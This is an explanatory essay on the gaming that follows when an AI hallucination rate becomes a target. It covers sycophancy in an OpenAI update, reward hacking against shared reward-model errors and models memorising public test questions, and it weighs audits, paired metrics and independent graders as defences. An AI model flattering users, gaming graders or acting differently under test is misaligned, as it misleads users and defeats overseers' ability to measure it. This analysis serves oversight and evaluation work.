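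The monitoring also failed. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the positive figures. It later called this the wrong decision, and said it would treat problems such as hallucination and deception as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was qualitative.

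OpenAI did not report whether the update also raised the rate of factual errors. The update could have raised it, because a model that agrees with a user's false belief tells the user something false. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, so it is informative to monitor. The case shows that training on such a measure can still cause harm.

### How people respond to targets

Staff who review outputs, define errors, choose samples or handle complaints can affect an AI system's reported hallucination rate. There seems to be no published study of what they do when that rate becomes a target, so the evidence below comes from other kinds of work where people could also affect the reported figures.

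Reviewers with a quota may check less carefully. The US patent office gives its examiners less time per application after each promotion. Frakes and Wasserman, in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2017), found that examiners with less time searched less for earlier inventions and approved more applications. If a company requires staff to review 95% of high-risk answers without giving them enough time, it should expect them to check less and approve more. Planting errors among the answers would reveal the problem, provided reviewers can't tell which errors were planted.

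Definitions tend to narrow when they determine who has met a target. English ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but their staff decided which calls were life-threatening. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that the share of emergency calls in this category ranged from under 10% to over 50% between services. Some of that variation may have been honest disagreement. The paper also describes services that recorded many more responses just under eight minutes than just over, which is harder to explain innocently. A bank could similarly narrow its definition of hallucination by classifying a wrong fee that its model copied from an outdated page as a documentation error.

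Choosing an easier sample is another way to meet a target. In March 2003, the government measured English emergency departments for one week against a target of dealing with patients within four hours. In a British Medical Association survey, about two thirds of departments reported taking temporary measures that week, such as bringing in extra staff. Patients who came that week got faster care, but the result was a poor guide to the rest of the year. An AI team could get a similarly unrepresentative result by leaving difficult conversations out of the sample. In the bank's February traffic, removing tax questions would cut the measured rate from 3% to 2%, even though the model's answers would be the same.

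People may also stop reporting errors. US employers must record work injuries that need more than first aid, and many reward managers or workers for low injury rates. In a 2009 survey by the Government Accountability Office, more than a third of occupational health practitioners said they had been pressured to undertreat workers to keep injuries off the record. Undertreatment does more harm than a false record alone, because the injured worker also gets worse care.

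Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti (2008) compared the official injury records of 38 construction contractors with medical claims. Contractors with a poor safety climate, where workers thought management gave safety a low priority, had failed to record 81% of the injuries they should have, compared with 47% for contractors with a good climate. A company with a poor climate could therefore have more injuries and still report fewer. The study did not test incentives directly, so it can't show how much of the gap a target would cause.

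An AI operator with a target for reducing complaints could meet it by moving the report button into a menu, or by classifying complaints about wrong answers as requests for help. Staff who expect blame for an error may correct it quietly without logging it. No one knows how often any of this happens.

### Do the remedies work?

With **paired measures**, the organisation also sets a limit on something the team might sacrifice to meet the target. In the log, a team required to lower the error rate while keeping at least 720 correct answers per 1,000 questions could not have chosen the cautious version, which had 660. The Meta experiment is the strongest evidence for this approach, because the model's answers became shorter and less relevant until the reward covered detail and relevance.

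It is hard to choose the right metric to pair with a target. Bristol Eye Hospital met its targets for new patients partly by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, and a parliamentary committee heard in 2003 that at least 25 patients had lost some of their sight as a result. A second target for follow-up waits would have exposed this practice, but nobody had set one.

A correction for length can serve the same purpose. OpenAI subtracts 2.99 points from a model's HealthBench score for every 500 characters by which its average response exceeds 2,000, and adds points for shorter responses. It doesn't tell the model about the adjustment. A response-level hallucination rate needs the opposite safeguard, because short answers already score better on it.

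**Hidden audit samples** work well against memorisation. Jackson and colleagues published 600 of their 6,000 original questions and kept the rest private. Models trained on the published questions should do better on those than on the private ones. Artificial Analysis compared 86 models on the revised test in October 2026 and found that scores were on average 0.2 points lower on the public questions, with a correlation of 0.991 between scores on the two sets. This suggests that memorisation was not widespread, although an average could conceal one or two models that had been trained on the public questions. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had already given private tests more weight in its overall index to prevent gaming.

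In a live system, an independent team can draw the audit sample at random from all traffic after the period has ended. Engineers then can't prepare for a particular week, as the emergency departments did, and the model can't behave differently for the test because it has already answered. But this sampling doesn't stop a model from declining too many questions or giving vague answers everywhere.

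**Independent graders.** A developer can train a model against several graders, or train against one and measure with another. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* recommends averaging several reward models so that training depends less on the mistakes of any one model. Artificial Analysis now grades its legal benchmark with a panel of three models instead of one.

Using several graders helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If three graders each miss 20% of hallucinations independently, all three will miss only 0.8%. But if half of the hallucinations each grader misses also fool the other two, all three will miss at least 10%, and training will push the model towards that kind of error. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al.) found that groups of reward models reduced reward hacking without eliminating it, because the models in a group shared some errors. A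 grader that uses different evidence, such as private documents instead of web pages, is probably more useful than a second model with the same instructions.

**Separating reporting from blame.** A Danish law of 2001 let air traffic controllers report their mistakes confidentially and without punishment. Denmark's air traffic control service received about 980 reports in the first year, compared with about 15 the year before. The increase almost certainly came mainly from controllers reporting more of their mistakes, not making more of them. The law also made it an offence not to report, so these protections can't explain the whole increase.

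For an AI operator, this means that the people who receive error reports should not also decide pay or discipline, and that nobody should have a target for reducing the number of reports. A successful reporting system will make the figures look worse at first, and managers who don't expect this may abandon it just as it begins to work.

### A study of benefits and harms

To find out whether a target does more good than harm, researchers need a comparison group. A supplier that runs assistants for many business customers could set a hallucination target for a random half of the customers and measure both halves in the same way. Staff would have to keep their work for the two groups separate, or changes made to meet the target would spread to the group without one.

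The trial's main outcome should be a different measure from the rate the teams are trying to lower. Independent auditors would check a random sample of all questions, including the declined ones, using a definition fixed before the trial. They would count correct answers, wrong answers at each level of severity and needless abstentions. The researchers would decide in advance how many correct answers are worth losing to avoid one wrong one. Otherwise, each side could later choose a weighting that supported its view.

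An organisation could detect suppressed reports by comparing the number of errors that staff and users reported with the number that auditors found. If auditors found 20% fewer errors in the targeted group but staff and users reported 60% fewer, people had probably become less willing or less able to report them.

The trial would need about 80 customers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 6% to 5%. This assumes that auditors check 500 questions for each customer and that the true error rate typically varies by two percentage points between customers. Measuring every customer's rate before the trial would reduce the number of customers needed. The trial should also run for at least a year, since people may need time to learn how to game a target.

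A target can distort decisions and still improve outcomes, so a study of its effects needs to measure both. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye studied the four-hour target for English emergency departments. Doctors rushed decisions as the limit approached and admitted more patients to hospital, which raised costs. But the target also cut affected patients' waits by about 19 minutes, and their death rate fell by about 14%.
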